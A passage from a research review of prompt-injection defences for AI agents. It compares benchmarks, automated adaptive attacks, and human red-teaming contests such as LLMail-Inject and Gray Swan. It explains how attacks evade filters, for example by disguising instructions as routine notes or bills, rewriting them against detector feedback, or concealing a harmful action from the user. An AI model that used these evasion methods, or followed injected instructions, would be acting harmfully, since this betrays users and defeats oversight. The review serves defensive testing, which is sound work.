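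AgentDyn is an extreme test too, because every task needs replanning and contains a helpful instruction. Real workloads probably fall somewhere between AgentDyn and AgentDojo. AgentDyn also has only 60 user tasks, so each one changes benign utility by 1.67 points. The results show that these defences can fail badly on open-ended work, but not how often they would do so in a particular product.

None of the ten defences uses a language model to rewrite tool output, so we don't know how well the Sanitizer would do on AgentDyn. It looks for instructions unrelated to the user's task, so it might leave a shop's verification request in place. But AgentDyn's tasks would give it many more chances to repeat the mistake it made with the harmless bill.

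### Large attack sets with little variety

A test with thousands of attacks may be less thorough than it sounds, because many of them may be the same attack in different words. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on *PIPETTE* (2026), a study by He, Wang and colleagues in which agents trained on more attacks were often easier to hijack. The study measured the attack sets that developers use to train agents, not the ones that benchmarks use to test them.

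The researchers compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked an undefended model on 560 cases from AgentDyn and saved every attack that worked. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's saved attacks and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse than the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The strongest of the three new attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of cases and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%.

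The larger collection led to a weaker agent in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but the evidence for this pattern is limited. The gap on Qwen3-4B was 19 hijacked cases to 11, and the other three were one or two cases each. As Zorz points out, the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

He and colleagues looked for repetition more directly by checking which attack techniques each collection covered. A language model described how each successful attack diverted the agent. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a catalogue of techniques, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the catalogue explained attacks from a separate source. If a tool keeps finding new techniques, this score should rise as its collection grows.

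For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds of measurement. A third tool, rewarded for finding new techniques, reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a language model's judgment and on one outside source of attacks, but they support the idea that the two older tools mostly repeated the same techniques.

Both older tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that the tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A benchmark that counts differently worded attacks as different attacks would have the same problem. The number of techniques an attack set covers is more informative than the number of texts in it.

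### Guidelines for a sound benchmark

Bhagwatkar and colleagues end their audit with five guidelines:

- **Agent's choices:** The benchmark should not force tools on the agent or override its plan.
- **Task data:** Attack text should not replace information that the agent needs.
- **Utility checks:** These should test whether the agent achieved the user's goal, including the order of tool calls, the flow of data between them and partial success.
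- **Metrics:** Every benchmark should report benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate.
- **Attacks:** Benchmarks should include stronger attacks that adapt to the defence.

Benchmarks from 2026 follow some of these guidelines. AgentDyn reports all three metrics. It puts the attack text on its web pages in an advertisement, so the page's own content stays intact. However, its main results still use AgentDojo's standard template, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models.

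AutoDojo also reports all three metrics, and its attacks adapt to the defended agent. But it reuses the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so any remaining faults in those environments carry over.

MetaPI adds 183 attacks to 107 tasks from three ordinary agent benchmarks, which test useful work. For each attack, the software checks whether an outsider could really write text where the attack appears, whether adding it would damage the tool output, and whether the attacker's goal goes beyond what the outsider may legitimately decide. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so a higher amount doesn't count as an injection, but a request for the user's password does. MetaPI's attacks also adapt, and no defence in its tests combined strong security with strong utility. It measures utility only without attacks, so its results don't show how much work an agent completes while under attack.

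Researchers still test new defences on AgentDojo. *Render Before Reading* (September 2026) and *SecPO* (October 2026) both used AgentDojo's own release 1.2.1, not the version that Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired. *SecPO* included the old standard template in its tests, but it also ran adaptive attacks on 80 AgentDojo cases and tested its defence on AgentDyn.

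## Automated adaptive tests: what happens when the attacker adjusts to the filter

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked their own filter with stronger texts, including some that a language model rewrote after each failure, and 30.0% of the attacks got through. Other researchers have run adaptive tests on other filters and measured rates from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in how much the researchers let the attacker know about the filter, what a failed attempt reveals, and how many attempts they allow. The results also depend on the model behind the agent, because an attack that gets past the filter succeeds only if the agent follows it.

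### The firewall authors' three-stage test

The test took place in AgentDojo's Slack environment. Each stage ran only on the cases in which the earlier stages had failed.

1. The first stage used AgentDojo's fixed template that names the tools the agent should call.
2. The second used seven new fixed templates, which disguise the injection as harmless background information.
3. In the third, a language model had 10 rounds to rewrite the attack. It knew how the defence worked, and it saw the defence's feedback along with examples of earlier successes and failures.

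The researchers compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, a filter in which a language model points out suspected injections and software then deletes the matching text. PromptArmor's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

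Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the tool output without the injection, and so depends less on telltale wording. That is plausible, but its whole lead comes from the first two stages, in which the texts were fixed. In the third stage, the attacker cut the share of cases the Sanitizer held from 87.5% to 70%, breaking one in five of them. Against PromptArmor, the attacker broke only one in eight of the remaining cases, but those were probably the hardest, since the easier ones had already been broken. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Sanitizer is weaker against an adaptive attacker, but the test also provides little evidence about which design copes better with one.

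The second stage also accounts for more than two-fifths of the Sanitizer's failures. Its seven templates didn't adapt to anything the Sanitizer did. They were just different fixed texts, written by people who understood this type of defence, yet they raised the score from zero to 12.5%.

The paper's conclusion that the three-stage strategy "bypasses all existing defenses" goes well beyond its tests of two defences in one environment. Slack may also be unusually easy to attack. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard template against an undefended GPT-4o mini, it worked in 71.4% of Slack cases, 63.9% of Banking cases and 43.6% of Travel cases. The attack's success rate against the Sanitizer across all environments might therefore be lower than 30.0%. But 10 rounds is a short search, and a longer one could only have raised the rate.

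### Attackers who know the filter

Researchers had run adaptive tests on agent defences before the Sanitizer existed. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the agent's model and the defence. With the models' internal weights, a program can calculate which changes to a text are likely to help the attack. The researchers tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases, using two small open models, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

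One of the eight, the ProtectAI detector, flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. The second agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had followed only 9% of the original attacks with no defence. The adapted attacks succeeded far more often against this agent with a defence than the original attacks had without one, which suggests that the original attacks had made both the agent and the defences look safer than they were.

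These models are small and old by now, and an attacker can't usually obtain the weights of a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that an attacker doesn't need them. In their tests of detectors, a language model generated new attack texts and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A falling score shows that the last change helped even if the detector still caught the text, which an attacker couldn't tell from the verdict alone. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take.

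This search succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like routine workplace notes and made no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector that flagged such notes would also flag a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Detectors are easy to add to an agent, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks.

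The same kind of search worked on other designs:

| Defence | Earlier attack success rate | Rate with adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around tool output | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| MELON, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.95% | 76% |
| MELON, attacker with full knowledge | 0.95% | 95% |

The earlier rates come from fixed attacks on AgentDojo, sometimes with a different agent model from the one in the adaptive test, so the size of each jump is approximate. MELON's 0.95% is for GPT-4o, while the adaptive search against it used Llama 3.3 70B. The two MELON results are the most informative because they show how much the attacker gains from knowing the defence. The attacker reached 76% without knowing that MELON was there, and knowing the paper and the code added another 19 points.

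In all, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, some of which were designed to stop jailbreaks. They also ran a competition for human attackers, which the next section covers. They warn against ranking the defences by these results, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. None of the 12 was a filter that rewrites tool output, so the study did not directly test the Sanitizer's design.

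### AutoDojo: an attacker who sees only success

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo around a much weaker attacker, who has read the published literature on defences but doesn't know which one the agent uses. The attacker never sees a detector's score or the agent's reasoning, only how many times a planted text has worked. The researchers argue that an outsider would often have this information, since someone who tries to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive.

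The attacker also has to write a single text that works on several user tasks, because someone who plants an injection in a hotel review doesn't know whose agent will read it or what that user will have asked it to do.

The attacker is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It starts with published attacks and their success counts, suggests why some worked better than others, and writes a new attack. The agent then runs with its filter in place, and the new success count is added to the list. The process stops after six rounds for each attacker goal. The main tests covered 389 attacked cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments. Ma and colleagues left out Workspace because in 52.9% of its cases the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which provided little information for improving the attacks.

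The table shows attack success rates for four filters and two agent models. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's standard template.

| Filter | GPT-4o mini, fixed | GPT-4o mini, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 41.9% | 30.1% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
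| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 14.4% | 26.5% |

DataFilter is the filter in this group most similar to the Sanitizer. It is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool output, then returns the output without any injected instructions. Its developers trained it to do this, whereas the Sanitizer is an ordinary model with a prompt. On GPT-4o mini, about a third of adaptive attacks got past DataFilter, close to the Sanitizer's 30.0% in the three-stage test. The attackers and test cases differed too much to treat one result as confirmation of the other, but both show that rewriting tool output doesn't make a filter immune to adaptive attacks.

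In the first two rows, the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed template because the benchmark counts only newly written texts, even if an old one works better. A real attacker could use whichever works best, so the adaptive rates for weak defences underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

PIGuard's two adaptive rates, 28.0% and 4.6%, come from the same filter protecting different agents. Most of the difference arose in one environment:

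| Environment | Attacked cases | PIGuard with GPT-4o mini | PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 56.3% | 1.4% |
| Slack | 105 | 15.2% | 6.7% |
| Travel | 140 | 8.6% | 6.4% |

These percentages correspond to about 109 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini, 81 of them in Banking, and about 18 on Gemini, 2 of them in Banking. Even without a filter, adaptive attacks in Banking succeeded 23.6% of the time against Gemini, compared with 67.4% against GPT-4o mini. Attacks that get past PIGuard in Banking tend to look like part of a normal bill, and GPT-4o mini seems more willing to act on such text. An attack success rate for PIGuard is therefore misleading without the name of the agent's model.

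Adaptive attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a more resistant model. Their success rate was 1.8% without a defence and 0.8% with PIGuard. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less secure, although it is a stronger model than the others. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on it, but 8.2% of the adaptive ones succeeded, and benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The results on AgentDyn were similar. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attacker's success rate rose from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 21.4% to 36.6% against DataFilter. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences may be chance. They also found that filters did worse when the user let more of the task depend on what the agent read, and that some defences that restrict the agent's actions performed much better. Later sections cover both findings.

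AutoDojo and the study by Nasr and colleagues differ on which detector is stronger. Nasr and colleagues found PIGuard the hardest to bypass, but AutoDojo bypassed PIGuard more often than it bypassed ProtectAI on GPT-4o mini. One reason may be how each team connected the detector to the agent. In the AutoDojo tests, the software checked each sentence separately and deleted only those that the detector flagged. Because their results conflict, neither study gives developers a reliable ranking of detectors.

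### Comparing defences on the same cases

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six adaptive attack programs against seven defences. Their attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, watches how the agent behaves and revises the text, but has no access to the model's weights. For each defence, the researchers compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher.

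The choice of test cases makes this gap hard to interpret. The fixed attacks ran on 420 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so the researchers picked 40 in which the undefended agent was already vulnerable. Part of the increase could come from that selection.

A fairer check is to compare each defence with no defence on the same cases. The table gives average attack success rates for Qwen3-4B across five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones.

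| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.86% | 20.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.52% | 12.5% |

PIGuard cut the attack success rate by nine-tenths against fixed attacks, but the agent did no better with it than without it when the attacks were adaptive. The choice of vulnerable cases can't explain this, because it applies equally to every row in the right-hand column. With only forty cases, one case changes the result of a single attack by 2.5 percentage points, so the small difference between PIGuard and no defence isn't meaningful. Meta SecAlign's much lower rate is less likely to be due to chance.

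He and colleagues also trained an agent to check each planned action against the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on average, and the most successful one worked in 3 out of 40 cases (7.5%). This is a good result, but it comes from the defence's own developers, as the Sanitizer's first results did.

### Filters for agents that use web pages

Some agents operate a browser from screenshots, so their filters have to judge images as well as text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but had a button that led to a harmful destination.

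The attacker had information on how each defence made its decisions, including any prompts or examples the defence used, but had no access to its weights. After each attempt, it received the defence's explanation or full response. It had at most 10 rounds per page, and the test used 180 pages for each kind of agent.

The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent. Adaptation added less than this figure suggests, because the defences had already let through an average of about 81% of the fixed pop-ups for one kind of agent and 78% for the other. Most of the defences hardly reduced the success of these fixed pop-ups, which were new and had less obvious wording. Several of the same defences brought attack success close to zero in a separate test with pop-ups from an older benchmark, which state the harmful request openly.

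SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an injection in the screenshot, shows what adaptation added:

| Defence and agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's early success came from a check on how visually complex the page was. The attack pages happened to have plain borders, which set off the alarm. The borders had little to do with whether the pop-up was malicious, and the attacker could change the background. DeAction checks whether each proposed click fits the user's task, and its results varied more with the kind of agent. With the agent that sees page elements, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

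Zhang and colleagues then retrained one of the detectors, WARD, on their attack pages. The original had missed about nine in ten of the fixed pop-ups, and the retrained version stopped them all. But when the researchers replaced the attacks with legitimate notices, the retrained version raised false alarms on 38.9% of pages for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers didn't run a new adaptive search against the retrained detector, so its perfect score also covers only known attacks.

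### Google DeepMind's test of current models

By late 2026, the models behind agents had become much better at ignoring injections on their own. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well this resistance holds against a stronger automated attacker. They turned off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so the main results are for the models alone.

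The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They worked in parallel, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, for a total of 320. After each try, the attackers saw what the target had done and a score, which gave partial credit for, say, getting the target to call the right tool with the wrong arguments. In the main test, they couldn't see the target's private reasoning.

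The researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record health measurements. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model sticks to the user's request rather than whether it can recognise a dangerous action. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

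| Target model | Resisted the first 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Even the most resistant model failed in about a third of scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the next 170. A test that stopped at 150 queries would have missed more than half of these failures.

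The attacker's ability mattered even more. When any of three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. A developer who had tested it only with those attackers would have seen a perfect score. An adaptive test can therefore saturate like a static benchmark if the attacker is too weak.

Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. In another test, Gemini 4 Argon added its successful approaches to a shared collection as it worked through the scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted 150 queries in 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% when the collection stayed fixed.

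The team also ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's ordinary commercial service, with Google's outside defences switched on. The attacker had 25 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases and succeeded in 6 of them (7.5%). Prompt Siren, an openly available attack program, succeeded in 2. With so few cases, the true rate for the stronger attacker could be from roughly 3% to 16%.

The difference between these 6 successes and the near-total failure of the same model in the main table doesn't show how much the filters helped, because the small test differed in other ways too. It used GLM-5.3 as the attacker instead of Gemini 4 Argon, far fewer queries, and AgentDojo's openly harmful goals, which a model may refuse because they look dangerous. The choice of attacker probably explains little, because GLM-5.3 also did well in the main scenarios, where Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted its first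 150 queries only 10.6% of the time. To separate the effect of the filters from that of the query budget and the goals, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same cases with the filters on and off. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using several layers of defence, because training the model may not be enough.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Ma and colleagues object to some of the advantages that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers. The attack search could use the detector's internal scores, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and advice from human experts. Ma and colleagues think such results show that a defence can be broken in principle but don't measure the practical risk. The human help also makes the tests hard to repeat.

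The number of attempts raises a similar doubt. An outsider trying to hijack a particular company's agent has to get each new text in front of it, perhaps in a separate email, and can't always see the result. Hundreds of failed attempts might also attract attention. Bhagwatkar and colleagues make a related point in defence of the Sanitizer, that an attacker needs much more capability to get past it than to get past PromptArmor.

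Nasr and colleagues had already argued for testing against strong attackers in 2025, citing two principles from computer security. The first is Kerckhoffs's convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. The second is that attackers should be given ample computation. Some protections, such as encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a rented cluster of processors doesn't offer this kind of security, so if a tester stops early, the result shows only how long the tester was willing to try. They add that an experiment can't prove a defence robust and can at most show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

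The adaptive studies also provide some direct evidence on how much each advantage matters.

AutoDojo's attacker, which saw only success counts, succeeded against PIGuard in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o mini. When Ma and colleagues also gave it the detector's scores and the reasons for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%. The attacker had started to write texts that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. More detailed feedback therefore doesn't always help an attacker, although a search designed to use it might do better. Real attackers can sometimes get such feedback, because anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or the ProtectAI detector and read its scores in private.

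An attacker who didn't know about MELON still beat it 76% of the time. Keeping a defence's design secret might make attacks less successful, but it wouldn't have helped much in this case.

How much a limit on attempts would help depends on the target. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so even a strict limit would have made little difference. Against Gemini 4 Argon, more than half of the successful attacks came after the 150th query, and a limit of 150 queries would have prevented them.

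An attacker can practise on a different agent before attacking the target. Zhang and colleagues refined pop-ups against one model, then tried them unchanged on agents built on two other models with the same defences. The average success rate was between 84% and 95%, depending on the model and the kind of agent. The victim's company would have seen no failed attempts before the real attack. This assumes the attacker can obtain or imitate the victim's defence, which is easy for a published detector and harder for a private one.

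The evidence mostly favours testing with strong attackers, at least for filters that are public or can be bypassed in a few attempts. The objection is stronger for a resistant model behind a private filter, where an attacker may need hundreds of queries. How much protection that gives depends on whether anyone is monitoring the queries, and in these studies the defender could never block an attacker after repeated failures.

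## Human attackers in competitions

Programs carried out most of the attacks in these adaptive tests. Researchers also recruit people through public red-teaming contests, in which volunteers try to break a system with its owner's permission. The organisers set up an agent, for example with a simulated inbox, and give it a user's request. A participant writes text that an outsider might plant, such as an email, and submits it through a website. After the agent runs, software checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The participant sees part of the result and tries again. The best scorers win prizes.

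Nasr and colleagues ran a contest alongside their automated search. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's contest to attack an email assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The three contests differ in ways that affect what their results mean.

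| | Nasr and colleagues | Abdelnabi and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 500 | 839 | 464 |
| Defences outside the model | In some challenges | In every challenge | Switched off |
| What participants knew about them | Not that they might be there | Which ones, and how they worked | Not applicable |
| Feedback after an attempt | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the result | Which steps had worked, but not the assistant's reply | The agent's response, and a score on request |

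### People and automated search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Part of the money went to whoever found the shortest working text for each challenge, which gave people a reason to keep looking after their first success. AgentDojo's code scored the attempts, but it sometimes made mistakes, so human judges ruled on appeals.

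People and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios, which paired defences with different models. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search, which the researchers expect would do much better with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The number and variety of people therefore probably contributed a lot to their perfect combined score.

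Participants found 265 working attacks against delimiters, 178 against repeating the user's request, 123 against detectors in what the paper calls the strictest setting, and 69 against MELON. These counts show that people can bypass each defence, but not which defences are stronger, because popular challenges collect more successes.

The success rates per submission don't rank the defences reliably either. In one Slack task, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the Prompt Guard 2 detector. In a travel task, the rate for the same model with reasoning turned on was 12.8% without the ProtectAI detector and 32.5% with it. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or attackers used on one version what they had learned on the other. The organisers also tested each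 defence on only one pair of user task and attacker goal.

### LLMail-Inject: four defences on an email assistant

In Microsoft's contest, a simulated user asked an email assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The participant had written one of those messages. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the message, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant then sent a particular text to a particular address. At the hardest level, that text had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants were not penalised for failed attempts.

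The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The organisers tested four defences, first separately and then all together:

- **Prompt Shield** is Microsoft's commercial detector, which classifies the text of the email.
- **TaskTracker** compares the internal activity of a language model before and after it reads the email, to detect a change of task.
- **The LLM judge** is a language model with a prompt that tells it to flag injections.
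- **Spotlighting** is a version of the delimiter defence from the AgentDojo tests.

None of these rewrites the email, so the contest didn't test the Sanitizer's design.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and the second from March to April 2025. Participants made 461,640 submissions in all, containing 208,095 distinct texts. In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded at every step.

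This low rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because a team might fail hundreds of times before it succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that attempted a challenge eventually solved it. The middle column of the table gives this share for GPT-4o mini at the hardest level. The last column gives an average over all levels for only the teams that succeeded.

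| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Mean submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | – |

Combining the defences helped, but one team in six still bypassed them. The LLM judge was the most effective of the four, and successful teams needed far more attempts on average to bypass it. The number of attempts varied very widely between teams, so a typical team may have needed many fewer than the average.

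After the contest, the researchers ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant send an email. Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of them and the LLM judge caught 99.4%. Yet the table shows that nearly a third of the teams that attacked the judge got past it. Both results are possible because many of the 25,323 texts were aimed at other defences, and because a team could submit hundreds of texts but needed only one to get through.

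The contest also produced evidence in favour of filters. About 12% of the submissions that a defence flagged would otherwise have completed the attack, compared with less than 2% of those that no defence flagged. Submissions that looked harmless enough to pass were usually worse at getting the assistant to act. AutoDojo's automated attacker had the same difficulty when it had access to the detector's scores.

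For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked the first phase's attacks along with close paraphrases. Nobody then got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o mini. This is the best result for layered defences in the three contests, but the second phase drew only 218 new participants and a quarter as many submissions as the first. The organisers also changed everything at once, so it's unclear which change helped. The attacks seem to have become harder to detect, since the original Prompt Shield caught only 42.5% of those in the second phase.

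The assistant's narrow job may have helped the defences too. The user only asked for summaries and answers, so any instruction to send an email was suspicious. Real users often want their assistant to send emails, so a filter would have to decide which requests are legitimate.

### The Gray Swan contest: models without filters

Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer screen. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters, so the results measure how well a model resists attacks that have already passed any filter. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

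The attackers also had to hide the attack, so the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then reply to the user without revealing it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, code checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in Microsoft's contest, the rate per attempt makes the models look safer than other measures do. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

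These rates would also have been roughly two to four times as high under the usual definition of attack success, which counts harmful actions alone and doesn't require concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the contest's other conditions in only about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in about a quarter of the cases where it carried out the action.

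The number of successful attacks on each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Participants may have been far from running out of ideas, or they may have kept reusing the ones that worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation, and these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

To test how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers ran 2,679 successful ones against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants a text that works on many agents is therefore better off developing it against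 a resistant model than a weak one.

Anthropic proposed the contest and also makes the model with the lowest rate. However, participants saw only made-up model names, and most models had a similar number of attackers, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. The organisers ran each attempt only once, which is a bigger source of error because many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

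### Replaying contest attacks on newer models

By autumn 2026, these attacks had mostly stopped working on the strongest models. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), state that replayed Gray Swan attacks succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the March 2026 paper, the rates were 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement is large, although the two sets of attacks may differ because Gray Swan has held more rounds since then.

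Kurakin and colleagues conclude that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation, especially on Gemini, but replaying the contest's attacks can't establish that. Contestants wrote them by trial and error against earlier models, and in a replay nobody revises an attack when the new model resists it. A replay is therefore a static test, like running AgentDojo's fixed template.

The March attack set also favours resistant models. Only 44 of its 2,679 attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, and most came from less resistant models. Attacks that work on less resistant models rarely work on more resistant ones, so a resistant model would score well on this set even if its developer had never seen it.

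Gray Swan gives participating labs the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, to help them make their models more resistant. If a developer trains a model on those attacks, a low success rate when they are replayed partly measures how well the model recognises texts it has already seen.

A high replay rate is more informative, because it shows that a model is vulnerable to attacks nobody designed for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest's attacks on models that hadn't taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 32% against Meta SecAlign and 22.8% against GPT-5. In earlier agent benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Old attacks written by people can therefore expose weaknesses that template attacks miss.

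The same researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the general techniques in the contest data. Without revision after failures, 18% worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Techniques can therefore keep working in new texts, not just in the ones that first used them. The automated attacks of Kurakin and colleagues also support this, since they succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of new scenarios.

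Only a live contest can show whether people can still successfully attack the newest models. Gray Swan planned to repeat its contest with new scenarios, and developers now use it as an outside test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists a prompt-injection test from Gray Swan's arena and the company's public bug bounty among its outside evaluations.

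### How contests differ from real attacks

People think of attacks that an automated search may miss, and a contest gives hundreds of people a reason to try. A successful attack is strong evidence that a weakness exists, but failure is harder to interpret because it depends on who took part and how long they tried. In the Gray Swan contest, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the models might have looked much safer without them.

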